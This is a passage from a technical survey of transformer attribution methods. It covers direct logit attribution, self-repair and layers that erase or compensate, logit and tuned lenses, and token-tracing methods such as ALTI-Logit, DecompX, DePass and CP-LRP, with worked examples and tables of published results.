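LRP passes relevance back through every layer to the input tokens, whereas direct logit attribution stops after one step, dividing the logit among the vectors that the attention heads and MLPs added to the final residual stream. CP-LRP makes the same division at the start of its backward pass, when it treats the final normalisation factor as a constant and splits the stream's relevance among the vectors summed in the stream.

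### The terms of the sum

The earlier formula for the logit as a sum held the factor of the final normalisation constant. With that factor written out, the formula for a model that uses RMSNorm is

logit = w · x / σ = (w · e + Σ w · hᵢ + Σ w · mₗ) / σ

Here x is the final residual stream at the position of the prediction, and σ is its root mean square. The embedding is e, and hᵢ and mₗ are the outputs of the heads and MLPs. The output direction w is the token's unembedding vector with RMSNorm's trained scale folded in. A component's direct share is its term in this sum. With LayerNorm, one also subtracts the mean from each component's output, and the trained shift adds a constant that belongs to no component. An MLP's share divides further among its neurons.

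The logit is hard to split because σ depends on all the components together. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) derive the formula for a Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind and keep σ at its value in the actual run. The shares then add up exactly to the logit, so the formula is a good check on an implementation. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) added up the recorded outputs of every component in the language model Qwen3-4B, and the total matched the model's logit difference with a mean error of 0.045.

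McGrath and colleagues also point out that only components at the position of the prediction can have a direct share of the logit. Anything computed at an earlier position has to pass through an attention head to affect the logit, and its effect is counted as part of that head's share. The only embedding in the sum is therefore that of the prompt's last token.

### An example with three components

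Suppose the embedding is (1, 0), one head adds (2, 1), one MLP adds (0, 3), and the output direction is (1, 1). The final residual stream is (3, 4), its root mean square σ is 3.54, and the logit is 7/3.54 = 1.98. The last column shows how much the logit falls when we remove one component, keep the others fixed and recompute σ.

| Component | Output | Dot product with (1, 1) | Direct share | Fall in the logit after removal |
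|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Head | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| MLP | (0, 3) | 3 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Sum | (3, 4) | 7 | 1.98 | 0.46 |

The head's share of the logit is 0.85, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.19. Without the head, the stream is (1, 3) and σ drops from 3.54 to 2.24, so the two remaining shares grow by 58%. Normalisation gives every stream the same length, so the logit depends only on the stream's direction. In this example the logit is at most 2, reached when the stream points along (1, 1), and (1, 3) is close enough to that direction to give 1.79.

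Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for this effect. If σ′ is the factor after the removal and Δshare is the change in the head's own share,

Δlogit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · logit + (σ/σ′) · Δshare

In the example, this is 0.58 × 1.98 − 1.58 × 0.85 = −0.19. A single head in a real model changes σ much less, but the first term multiplies the whole logit. If the logit is 15 and σ falls by 2%, the first term is about 0.3, which is enough to cancel the loss of a head whose share was 0.3.

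Rushing and Nanda measured σ for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct share was largest. σ fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% when they replaced it with the head's average output, and on all of them when they set it to zero. According to them, a head with a large share usually writes in a direction that other components have also written in, so removing its output shortens the stream.

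### Differences between logits

Dividing a logit difference rather than a single logit can greatly change a component's share. Suppose a competing token has the output direction (0, 1). Its logit is 4/3.54 = 1.13, and the difference between the two logits is 0.85. To divide this difference, one uses the difference between the two output directions, (1, 0). The embedding's share is then 0.28, the head's is 0.57, and the MLP's is zero because it added 0.85 to both logits.

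When there is no obvious competitor, McGrath and colleagues subtract the average logit of the whole vocabulary from the predicted token's logit, as do Rushing and Nanda. A head or layer therefore still gets credit for ruling out tokens that were never plausible.

### Splitting a head's share by position

A head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to. If the head puts weight aⱼ on position j, and oⱼ is that position's value vector after the head's output matrix, then position j has the share

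aⱼ · (w · oⱼ) / σ

Suppose the head in the example puts a weight of 0.8 on a position with o = (2.5, 0) and 0.2 on one with o = (0, 5), so its output is (2, 1). The first position gets 0.57 of the logit and the second gets 0.28. The first therefore has only twice the second's share, although it has four times the attention weight. As in CP-LRP, the query and the keys get none of the logit.

These shares belong to positions, not input tokens. By the later layers, the stream at a position contains information that earlier heads moved there from other tokens, so tracing a share back to the prompt's words requires another method, such as ALTI-Logit.

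### The logit lens as a running total

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, as if the model ended there. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes this as setting every later update in the full sum to zero. The lens thus gives running totals of the direct shares, except that it recomputes σ at each layer.

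| Stream after | Running total of direct shares | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.28 | 1.41 |
| Head | 1.13 | 1.79 |
| MLP | 1.98 | 1.98 |

Subtracting successive lens readings would assign 1.41 to the embedding and 0.19 to the MLP, although the MLP's direct share is three times the embedding's. The lens is useful for seeing which token scores highest at an intermediate point in the residual stream, but the differences between its readings don't measure each component's contribution.

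Even for that purpose, the logit lens works only on some models. In GPT-2, its readings approach the final prediction fairly steadily from layer to layer. But in BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open language models, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers the lens's top token was often the input token itself rather than a plausible continuation. They also found that, at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution over tokens differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits.

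Belrose and colleagues suggest two causes. Later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, so setting their updates to zero produces a stream unlike any the unembedding normally receives. Layers may also represent the same information in different directions. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

Training the tuned lens adjusts A and b to bring its reading as close as possible to the model's final output, without changing the model. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and had much less bias.

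In exchange, the tuned lens's readings are no longer partial sums. A and b approximate what the later layers usually do, so the lens predicts the final output from an intermediate stream, whereas the direct shares measure what each component wrote. The prediction can also depend on the text used to fit the lens. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a related type of fitted lens on Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, a lens fitted on English text and one fitted on Chinese text gave different top tokens for every prompt, although both were applied to the same streams. Lenses fitted on different samples of the same language gave different top tokens for at most 10% of prompts.

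### Effects that pass through later layers

A component's direct share of a logit leaves out its indirect effect through later layers, which can be much larger. In McGrath and colleagues' experiments, the early layers had almost no direct share, yet removing one had a large effect.

Gao and Gao measured how much of a head's influence takes each route. They gave Qwen3-4B prompts containing up to twelve example sentences, each followed by an invented label such as "foo" or "bar", and then a new sentence to label. They compared each prompt with a version in which a change of class pushed the answer towards the other label. In one comparison, the logit difference fell by 1.33. By direct share, the heads in the last six of the 36 layers accounted for 1.12 of this fall and the heads in layers 21 to 29 for 0.36. The late MLPs offset 0.25 of it.

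Direct shares thus point to the last six layers. But Gao and Gao also identified about ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers, which find the example sentences of the matching class and copy their labels. Inserting the outputs of twenty of these heads from one version of the prompt into the other produced about 60% of the difference between the versions. When they also held the outputs of the later heads and MLPs fixed, only about a third of that effect remained. Direct logit attribution credits the readers with that third and credits the rest to the later components that used their output.

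The proportion depends on the model. In Llama-3.2-3B, preventing later layers from responding did not reduce the readers' effect, so the direct route was enough to produce it.

### Components that erase earlier writing

A direct share also assumes that what a component wrote is still in the residual stream at the end. Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some components clear space in the stream by removing what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues found a clear case in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers of eight heads (*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, 2023).

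The projection ratio a · b / ‖b‖² measures how much of a head's output b is still present in the residual stream a at later points. A value of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means none of it remains. For one head in the first layer, the ratio on 300 samples of training text stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of the first head's output.

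To test whether these six heads were responding to the first one, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the vectors that the six heads used to compute their values. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so the removal by the six heads depended on the first head's output.

The erasure also appears in the logit shares. Across 30 text samples, Janiak and colleagues measured how much the first head and the later heads' response to it each contributed to the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the later heads cancelled 61% of what the first head seemed to contribute.

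Janiak and colleagues then built four prompts on which the first head's share was misleading. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". The head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its share stayed the same on all four prompts and with 300 replacement texts, so the head cannot have been using the mention of a cupboard to choose the word. Four other heads with large shares lost most of their share in the same test.

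The shares were calculated correctly, but it is a mistake to read the first head's share without the erasing heads' negative shares, which appear in the same sum. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, which cancels a constant share of this kind, and checking the results with activation patching.

One head in one small model is weak evidence of how common erasure is. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for it in seven families of open models. They measured the cosine similarity (0 for unrelated vectors, −1 for opposite ones) between the vectors that successive layers add to the stream. In five families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 on roughly 100,000 tokens. A value below −0.1 would be extremely unlikely for two random vectors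 with as many dimensions as those in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the effect.

Patrawala and colleagues also scaled one layer's output from zero to twice its normal size in the stream that the next layer received. The larger the output, the more strongly the next layer opposed it, and the relationship was nearly linear. The next layer cancelled the earlier output completely in some directions, but in others it added about half as much again.

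These measurements are of whole vectors rather than logits, and a layer can cancel something that doesn't affect the predicted token. Erasure was also strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, whereas the largest direct shares in Qwen3-4B came from the last six. Caution about erasure is therefore most needed when interpreting the direct shares of early components.

### Later layers that compensate

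McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts they tested, removing a layer lowered the logit of the predicted token by less than the layer's direct share. They had expected the logit to fall by at least that share, and by more if later layers depend on the removed layer's output. They used a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. They removed each attention layer and each MLP in turn by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, 15 for each test.

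To find out why, they computed each later layer's direct share before and after each removal. In two examples, attention layer 20 took on a much larger share when they removed an earlier attention layer. They call this the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs had also been lowering the logit of the predicted token, and they lowered it less after the layer promoting that token was removed.

These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. They were also regular, with the size of the direct share accounting for 92% of the variation in the response at layer 23. An earlier explanation for them was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

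How to read a component's direct share depends on whether a later component erases its output or a backup replaces it after removal. Suppose a component has a share of 1, and removing it leaves the logit unchanged. If a later component was erasing its output, that later component already had a share of −1 in the original run, and together they contributed nothing. If a backup took over, the backup's share was 0 in the original run and became 1 only after the removal. In that case the first component did produce the logit, and the removal test understates its role.

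Rushing and Nanda found that models compensate for the removal of single heads on ordinary text, not only for the removal of whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct share. If a head with a direct share of 0.5 is removed and the logit falls by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Across several model families, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where their direct shares were largest. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

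Some of this self-repair comes from normalisation alone. In the Pythia models, no other component follows a head in the last layer, so only a change in σ can compensate for its removal. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct share on average. They treat this figure as a rough indication, and in calculating it they count each token's percentage as 0 if it is negative and as 100 if it is above 100. They sometimes describe the figure as 30% of self-repair, but the calculation divides by the direct share.

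Another part of the compensation comes from a small number of neurons that erase less after the head is removed. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP restored at least 10% of the head's share on more than 40% of the tokens tested. The neurons that compensate vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens.

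It is still unclear why models compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that a later head does it if no earlier one has. On this view, compensation is a side effect of layers refining a prediction step by step. They also note that some basic heads, such as those that copy information from the previous token, do not seem to have backups, which is evidence against this view.

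### When the direct share is the right quantity

Direct shares are the right measure for identifying which components contributed directly to a logit in a particular run. For the last components in the network, they are also close to the full effect, apart from the change in σ, because no later component can use, erase or replace their output. They also work well for comparing two runs, because any change in a logit must come from a change in at least one component's direct share. McGrath and colleagues used this to trace the compensation to layer 20.

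Gao and Gao used them to measure how widely Qwen3-4B spreads its answer across heads. When the logit difference changed by 1.33, half of the direct change came from 14 of the model's 1,152 heads, and 80% came from 46. In SmolLM3-3B, which has 576 heads, the figures were 8 and 45. No head in Qwen3-4B contributed more than 0.2 to the logit difference in either direction, so one head can change it by at most 0.4, and a change of 1.33 needs at least four heads.

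The split by position limits how much a head can contribute directly. If a head puts total attention weight m on the label tokens, its direct contribution is at most m times the length of the difference the two labels make to its output, times the length of w, divided by σ. Gao and Gao conclude that a search for one responsible head would fail, even though a single head's attention pattern distinguishes the two classes.

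Direct shares are much less reliable for predicting the effect of removing a component. Gao and Gao expected that removing the seven late heads whose direct shares changed most would lower an average logit difference of 0.68 by 0.3 to 0.5. The difference fell by 0.16, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.56 to a rise of 0.24. Compensation could explain a smaller fall than expected, but the interval is too wide to establish that the effect was smaller.

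Removal is not a neutral standard either. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a high direct share and a perfect backup is irrelevant or important, and leave the question open. The answer depends on whether one wants to explain the actual run or predict a changed one, and a comparison of direct shares with activation patching has to account for that difference in purpose.

### Splitting the output direction into features

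A component's direct share of a logit is the dot product of its output with an output direction. This direction can also be split, as He and colleagues do. The word "bug" has a single unembedding vector, whether it refers to an insect or a software fault, so its logit alone doesn't show which meaning the model's prediction reflects.

Their method, Sparse Readout Prism, trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild vectors from a few reusable parts called features. It writes each token's unembedding vector as an average vector μ, plus a weighted sum of feature directions dᵢ, plus a remainder r:

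u = μ + Σ zᵢdᵢ + r

Each part's dot product with the normalised residual stream is its share of the logit. Because μ is the same for all tokens, its share cancels in a logit difference.

For the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B scored "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect". The features contributed 20.43 and the remainder −0.06, and the largest contributions came from features related to software defects. He and colleagues also tested whether the contributions could identify the intended sense of 20 ambiguous words in new sentences. With only eight features per sense, this method was right 89.9% of the time (averaged over senses), compared with 40.8% when they shuffled the sense labels while selecting features.

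The remainder is sometimes larger. On 8,009 logit differences from six models, the features alone favoured the correct token in 92.6% of cases, with a median error of 10.1%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 28% of the differences either had the wrong sign or were off by half or more. For one Gemma-4 model, replacing every unembedding vector with its reconstruction preserved the top token on only 33% of the streams tested. The Gemma-4 models also apply a non-linear function that limits the size of the logits, so any division of the sum, by component or by feature, applies only to the scores before that step.

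The two divisions can be combined, because the dot product is linear in both vectors. With σ held constant, each head's direct share splits into one part for each feature, plus its part of μ and the remainder. This would show, for example, whether a head raised the logit of "bug" through the word's software or insect meaning.

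## Tracing logit contributions back to input tokens

Direct logit attribution divides a head's contribution to the logit among positions, but by the later layers these positions hold information from several tokens. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, using a sparse autoencoder feature in layer 31 that responds to climate change. At the word "change" in "climate change", the feature's activation was 15.7. Their method attributed 16.5 to the token "climate", only 0.6 to "change" itself, and −1.4 to the other tokens combined.

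For example, suppose the prompt is "New York is", the residual stream has two entries, and there is no normalisation. The embedding of "York" is (0, 3). In layer 1, a head copies (3, 0) from "New" to the position of "York", so the stream there becomes (3, 3). In layer 2, a head at the position of "is" attends only to "York". Its matrices and the output direction together select the first entry of the stream at "York", so the head contributes 3 directly to the logit. Direct logit attribution assigns this 3 to the position of "York", although all of it came from "New".

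### ALTI-Logit

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, propose a method called ALTI-Logit, which works in five steps:

1. It splits the logit among the last token's embedding and the outputs of the attention blocks and MLPs at the final position, as direct logit attribution does.
2. It splits each attention output by source position. With the attention weights and normalisation factors held fixed, the output at position i is a sum of transformed vectors Tᵢⱼ, one for each position j that the block reads. The dot product of such a vector with the output direction is position j's update to the logit.
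3. For every layer, it builds a matrix C whose entry cᵢⱼ estimates what proportion of the vector at position i came from position j.
4. It multiplies the matrices of all the layers below the one in question. The entry mⱼₛ of the product M estimates how much of the stream at position j comes from input token s.
5. It gives token s the fraction mⱼₛ of position j's update, and adds this up over positions and layers.

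If two positions update a logit by 10 and 4, and a token makes up half of the stream at the first position and a quarter of the stream at the second, the token contributes 5 + 1 = 6 to the logit.

The matrix in step 3 comes from an earlier method, ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, developed. ALTI compares each transformed vector with the whole output yᵢ of the attention block, including the residual connection:

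cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖yᵢ‖ − ‖yᵢ − Tᵢⱼ‖) / Σₖ max(0, ‖yᵢ‖ − ‖yᵢ − Tᵢₖ‖)

The length ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A vector close to the full output gets a high proportion, and a vector whose distance from the output is greater than the output's own length gets none. In the example, the output at "York" is (3, 3), which has length 6. Both (3, 0) and (0, 3) are a distance of 3 from it, so each gets a proportion of ½. ALTI-Logit therefore divides the head's share of 3 into 1.5 for "New" and 1.5 for "York".

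The shares of the input tokens do not add up to the logit by themselves, because ALTI-Logit does not trace the direct shares of the MLPs any further. Arras and colleagues give the full sum, leaving biases aside:

Σₜ R(token t) + Σₗ R(MLP output of layer l at the final position) = logit

For this to hold, the direct share of the last token's embedding has to count towards that token.

The MLP terms can contain information we would want to attribute to a word. Ferrando and colleagues found a neuron in a late MLP of GPT-2 that raises the logits of singular nouns after "this" or "that". After "William described this", for example, it favours "movie" over "movies". ALTI-Logit attributes the neuron's contribution to the MLP and none of it to "this", although "this" presumably activates the neuron.

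When the output of an MLP at an earlier position reaches the logit through a later head, ALTI-Logit does divide that output among the tokens. But the matrix C covers only the attention block, so ALTI-Logit divides the output in the same proportions as the stream that the MLP read, regardless of which token the MLP responded to.

### One number for each pair of positions

Multiplying the matrices, a procedure called rollout, assumes that every intermediate vector is a weighted average of the input embeddings. Rollout originally used attention weights as the proportions. ALTI's proportions also account for the value vectors, but each is still a single number, and a head may read only one part of a vector. In the example, half of the stream at "York" comes from "New", but the layer-2 head uses only that half.

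Single proportions also cannot show that two tokens had opposite effects. Suppose the layer-2 head also subtracted half of the second entry, so that the head's share was 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. ALTI-Logit would give each token 0.75, even though "York" lowered the logit by 1.5.

Even a rough estimate of mixing can be better than none. Ferrando and colleagues compared ALTI-Logit with a simpler version, Logit, that skips steps 3 and 4 and treats each position as if it still held only its own token. They used both methods to explain GPT-2's grammatical choices and checked how highly each method ranked the word that determines the correct form. The score is the average of 1/rank for that word, so a perfect score is 1.

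| Type of sentence | Average distance in tokens | GPT-2 Small: Logit | GPT-2 Small: ALTI-Logit | GPT-2 XL: Logit | GPT-2 XL: ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "that unlucky person/people" | 2.1 | 0.951 | 0.807 | 0.932 | 0.615 |
| Subject and verb, shortest distance | 8 | 0.558 | 0.641 | 0.564 | 0.638 |
| Subject and verb, longest distance | 16.4 | 0.454 | 0.566 | 0.418 | 0.625 |

ALTI-Logit did better when the word was far from the prediction, and Ferrando and colleagues suggest that tracking the mixing helps with long contexts. But it did clearly worse when the word was close, so its estimates of mixing can move credit away from the right token. The scores for subjects and verbs are less reliable than the others because, as Arras and colleagues discovered, this benchmark took the first subject in the sentence as the correct answer even if it belonged to a different verb. With corrected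 labels, they measured about 0.81 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 Small, while the published figure was about 0.60.

### Carrying each token's vector forward

DecompX, by Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoids these proportions by keeping a separate vector for every token at every position. The stream at position i is then a sum of parts, one for each input token k:

xᵢ = Σₖ xᵢ₍ₖ₎

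At the start, the only nonzero part at each position is its own token's embedding. To update part k at position i, an attention head takes the attention-weighted sum of part k over all the positions it reads, multiplies it by the value and output matrices, and adds the result. LayerNorm subtracts each part's mean from it and divides the result by the standard deviation of the whole vector. The attention weights and standard deviations come from the actual run, so the parts still add up to the true vector.

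In the example, the stream at "York" consists of (3, 0) for "New" and (0, 3) for "York". The layer-2 head reads the first entry, so DecompX gives the head's whole share of 3 to "New".

Biases need an extra rule because they don't belong to any token. DecompX divides each bias vector b among the tokens in proportion to |b · zₖ|, where zₖ is token k's part of the vector to which the model adds b. The tokens' shares then add up to the full output, whereas in LRP biases absorb relevance.

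*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) proposes another way to split the final hidden state linearly into contributions from each input token. It then removes one token's contribution and measures how the next-word probabilities change, using a single forward pass.

Modarressi and colleagues tested whether carrying vectors forward works better than multiplying proportions. As a baseline, they used GlobEnc, an earlier rollout method based on the lengths of the transformed vectors, and extended it to include the MLPs. To make DecompX as similar to GlobEnc as possible, they also ran it without BERT's final classifier, ranking tokens by the length of their parts. They masked the tokens each method ranked highest and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class, where a larger fall is better.

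| Dataset | GlobEnc with MLPs | DecompX without the classifier | Full DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.326 | 0.288 | 0.627 |
| MNLI (inference) | 0.533 | 0.591 | 0.703 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 0.354 | 0.380 | 0.453 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 0.406 | 0.435 | 0.612 |

Carrying vectors forward improved results on three datasets and worsened them on SST-2. Passing the parts through the classifier gave a larger improvement on all four, because the scores explain the predicted class only after this step. Keeping vectors is therefore useful mainly because one can take their dot product with an output direction at the end, which is not possible with a table of proportions.

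### Dividing a neuron's output

Once the attention weights and normalisation factors are fixed, attention and normalisation pass on each part of their input separately. An MLP neuron applies a nonlinear activation function to the sum of the parts, so the parts alone don't determine how to divide its output among them.

Let layer 1 of the example contain an MLP neuron at the position of "York", with input weights (1, −⅓). The stream there is (3, 3), so the neuron receives 3 from "New" and −1 from "York". The total is 2, and with ReLU the activation is also 2. There are several ways to divide it:

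| Rule | "New" | "York" |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the contributions (DecompX) | 3 | −1 |
| By a softmax over the contributions (DePass) | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| In proportion, after subtracting the smallest contribution | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 2.5 | −0.5 |

All four divisions add up to 2. DecompX replaces the activation function f with a straight line through zero that has the right value at the actual input ζ:

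part k of the activation = (f(ζ) / ζ) · ζₖ

This is the identity rule of LRP, applied in the forward direction. It lets a token have a negative share of a positive activation, as "York" does here.

DePass follows the same procedure as DecompX for attention and normalisation but divides the neuron's activation by a softmax. If part m contributes aₘ to the neuron's input, its share of the activation is

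exp(aₘ) / Σₙ exp(aₙ)

Every part then gets a share between 0 and 1, so contributions that nearly cancel cannot produce very large shares. But "York" gets a small positive share even though the neuron would have been more active without it.

If the neuron writes its activation into the first entry of the stream at "York", the layer-2 head reads 3 + 2 = 5. The methods divide this as follows:

| Method | "New" | "York" |
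|---|---|---|
| Direct share by position | 0 | 5 |
| ALTI-Logit | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| DecompX | 6 | −1 |
| DePass | 4.96 | 0.04 |
| Fall in the head's share after removing the token's part | 5 | −1 |

In the last row, the attention weights stay fixed but the neuron's output is recomputed. DecompX gives the right figure for "York", and DePass comes close for "New". Neither method gets both tokens right, because the effects of removing them sum to 4 and these methods have to divide a total of 5.

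Because of the softmax, the shares depend on the size of the contributions as well as their ratio. Contributions of 3 and 2 give 73% and 27%, while contributions of 6 and 4 give 88% and 12%. A part that contributes nothing still gets a share, because exp(0) is 1. Applying the formula to all three tokens of "New York is" gives "is" 4.7% of the neuron at "York", even though the model cannot have used "is", which comes later. An implementation would have to exclude later tokens to prevent this.

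The result also depends on how one groups the tokens. In a prompt about the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, Hong and colleagues report scores of 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36 for the three pieces of "Darrieux", a total of 6.05. When they treated the surname as a single part from the start, it scored 4.12. With the proportional rule, a word's score always equals the sum of its pieces' scores.

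Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax is a heuristic and justify it by its results. They compared it with two linear rules on Llama-2-7B, using prompts about known facts, such as "Audible.com is owned by". The table gives the percentage change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Rule | Masking the top 10% of tokens (higher is better) | Keeping only the top 50% (lower is better) |
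|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.8 | 81.6 |
| In proportion, after subtracting the smallest | 64.8 | 87.7 |
| In proportion | 59.4 | 92.3 |

The softmax clearly ranked the tokens better on this model and dataset, possibly because the proportional rule produces large shares of opposite sign, which add noise over many layers. However, the test uses only the order of the tokens, so it is not evidence that the sizes of the shares are accurate.

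Including the MLPs improved DecompX's score in the masking test from 0.494 to 0.627 on SST-2, but barely changed it on QNLI (0.452 without them and 0.453 with them).

### What DePass found

DePass can start from any division of the residual stream into parts. Hong and colleagues used tokens, attention heads, neurons and directions in the stream.

The DePass paper compared token-level DePass with gradient and attention methods on factual prompts and on sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. The tests masked tokens in order of their scores and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. On Llama-2-13B, masking DePass's top tokens changed this probability much more than masking those of the other methods. When only the top tokens were kept, all the methods did about equally well, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead. The comparison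 did not include LRP, ALTI-Logit or DecompX, the methods most similar to DePass, so it doesn't show whether DePass improves on them.

Hong and colleagues also tested directly whether it helps to trace a position back to its source tokens. They put a false statement before a question and trained linear classifiers on the model's hidden states to recognise untruthful content. An earlier method, TACS, masks the tokens at the positions the classifiers flag. DePass instead splits the hidden states at these positions by input token and masks the tokens that contributed most to the "untruthful" classification. Both methods masked the same number of tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

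| Model and dataset | No statement | False statement | With TACS | With DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, CounterFact | 60.6 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | 57.5 | 10.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, TruthfulQA | 90.0 | 65.6 | 74.5 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 71.2 | 46.1 | 60.1 | 51.9 |

DePass did better in 10 of 12 comparisons. The exceptions were the two Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, which this experiment used as a multiple-choice test. On CounterFact, where the model completes a statement of fact, DePass did better with all six models, often by a wide margin. This is good evidence that the flagged positions often held information from other tokens and that DePass could identify those tokens.

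DePass can score each attention head or neuron by its direct and later effects on the logit. When Hong and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring components first, accuracy fell faster than with rankings based on activation size or gradients. DePass scored all 11,008 neurons in one MLP of Llama-2-7B in 7.2 seconds, while switching them off one at a time took 321 seconds.

They also split the hidden states at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B into a part that identifies the prompt's language and a part that contains everything else. They carried both parts to the last layer and converted each into logits. For a German question about the native language of the mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes, the language part gave the highest logits to words such as "nicht" and "keine", and the other part gave the highest logits to "Dutch" and pieces of "Holland". LRP could score each part but would not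 produce the vectors needed to compute these logits.

### Forward decomposition and LRP

DecompX and CP-LRP both keep attention weights and normalisation factors fixed and use the identity rule for activation functions. Apart from biases, these assumptions turn the network into a linear function of the embeddings eₖ for the given prompt, and token k's share of the logit is

R(k) = w · Jₖeₖ

where w is the output direction and Jₖ is the product of all the fixed matrices between token k and the final position, summed over every path. DecompX starts with eₖ and multiplies by the matrices on the way up, while CP-LRP starts with w and multiplies by them on the way down. The order of multiplication makes no difference to the result, so the two must agree if DecompX leaves out its bias rule and LRP's stabiliser ε is negligible. In the example, CP-LRP also gives 6 to "New" and −1 to "York".

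The bias-free version of DecompX therefore also shows how a complete CP-LRP should perform on BERT. In the masking test on SST-2, it scored 0.635, slightly above the 0.627 of full DecompX. Modarressi and colleagues still recommend including biases, because leaving them out can change whether a token seems to support or oppose the prediction.

DePass can disagree with CP-LRP because the softmax in DePass is not linear in the parts. ALTI-Logit also fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors, but it replaces the vectors with proportions. Sizes can also be propagated backwards, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes Information Flow Routes as propagating L1 mass (sums of absolute values) back through the residual stream. The result therefore depends less on the direction of the calculation than on whether a method keeps signed vectors and how it treats the MLPs.

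It matters a great deal for the cost:

| | ALTI-Logit | DecompX and DePass | CP-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Two forward | One forward, with every part carried separately | One forward and one backward |
| Kept at each layer | One proportion for each pair of positions | One vector for each position and part | The activations, with one relevance for each |
| Treatment of MLPs | Direct shares stay with the MLP | Divided among the parts | Passed back to the inputs |
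| Shares for | Tokens, heads and layers | Whatever parts one chose at the start | Tokens and every neuron in every layer |
| One run explains | One logit or logit difference | Every output | One logit or logit difference |

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the residual stream of Llama-2-7B at one layer takes about 8 megabytes at 16 bits per number. Splitting it into one part per input token multiplies this by 1,000, to about 8 gigabytes, though nearly half of the vectors are zero because no position can access later tokens. Hong and colleagues say that limited memory forces them to process the parts in groups, which takes longer.

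Forward decomposition is worth the extra computation for explaining many outputs of the same prompt, or a hidden state that has no single score. For one logit, CP-LRP takes much less computation and also covers all the neurons. ALTI-Logit is less precise than either, but Arras and colleagues found that it still identified the right words more often than LRP on GPT-2.

None of the methods in the table gives credit to queries and keys. Hong and colleagues explain that this is hard to add to a forward decomposition because an attention score is the product of a query and a key. If each has 1,000 parts, the score has a million products, one for each pair of parts. AttnLRP avoids this growth because it starts from a single output and has only one relevance value to divide at each score.

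## How attention-based analysis differs

CP-LRP, ALTI-Logit, DecompX and DePass all take a head's attention weights as given and measure what passed through them. Attention-based analysis uses the weights, or values computed from them, as a measure of each token's importance. The weights take no extra computation to obtain and are easy to draw as a heatmap, but most methods built on them are not specific to a particular output.

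### Tracing weights back to the input

The simplest method uses the final position's attention weights on the other positions, usually averaged over heads. In the later layers, each of those positions already holds information from several tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the effect of this mixing in a six-layer transformer they trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and compared the change in the model's output with the attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 for the first layer's weights, but between −0.11 and 0.29 for the other five layers.

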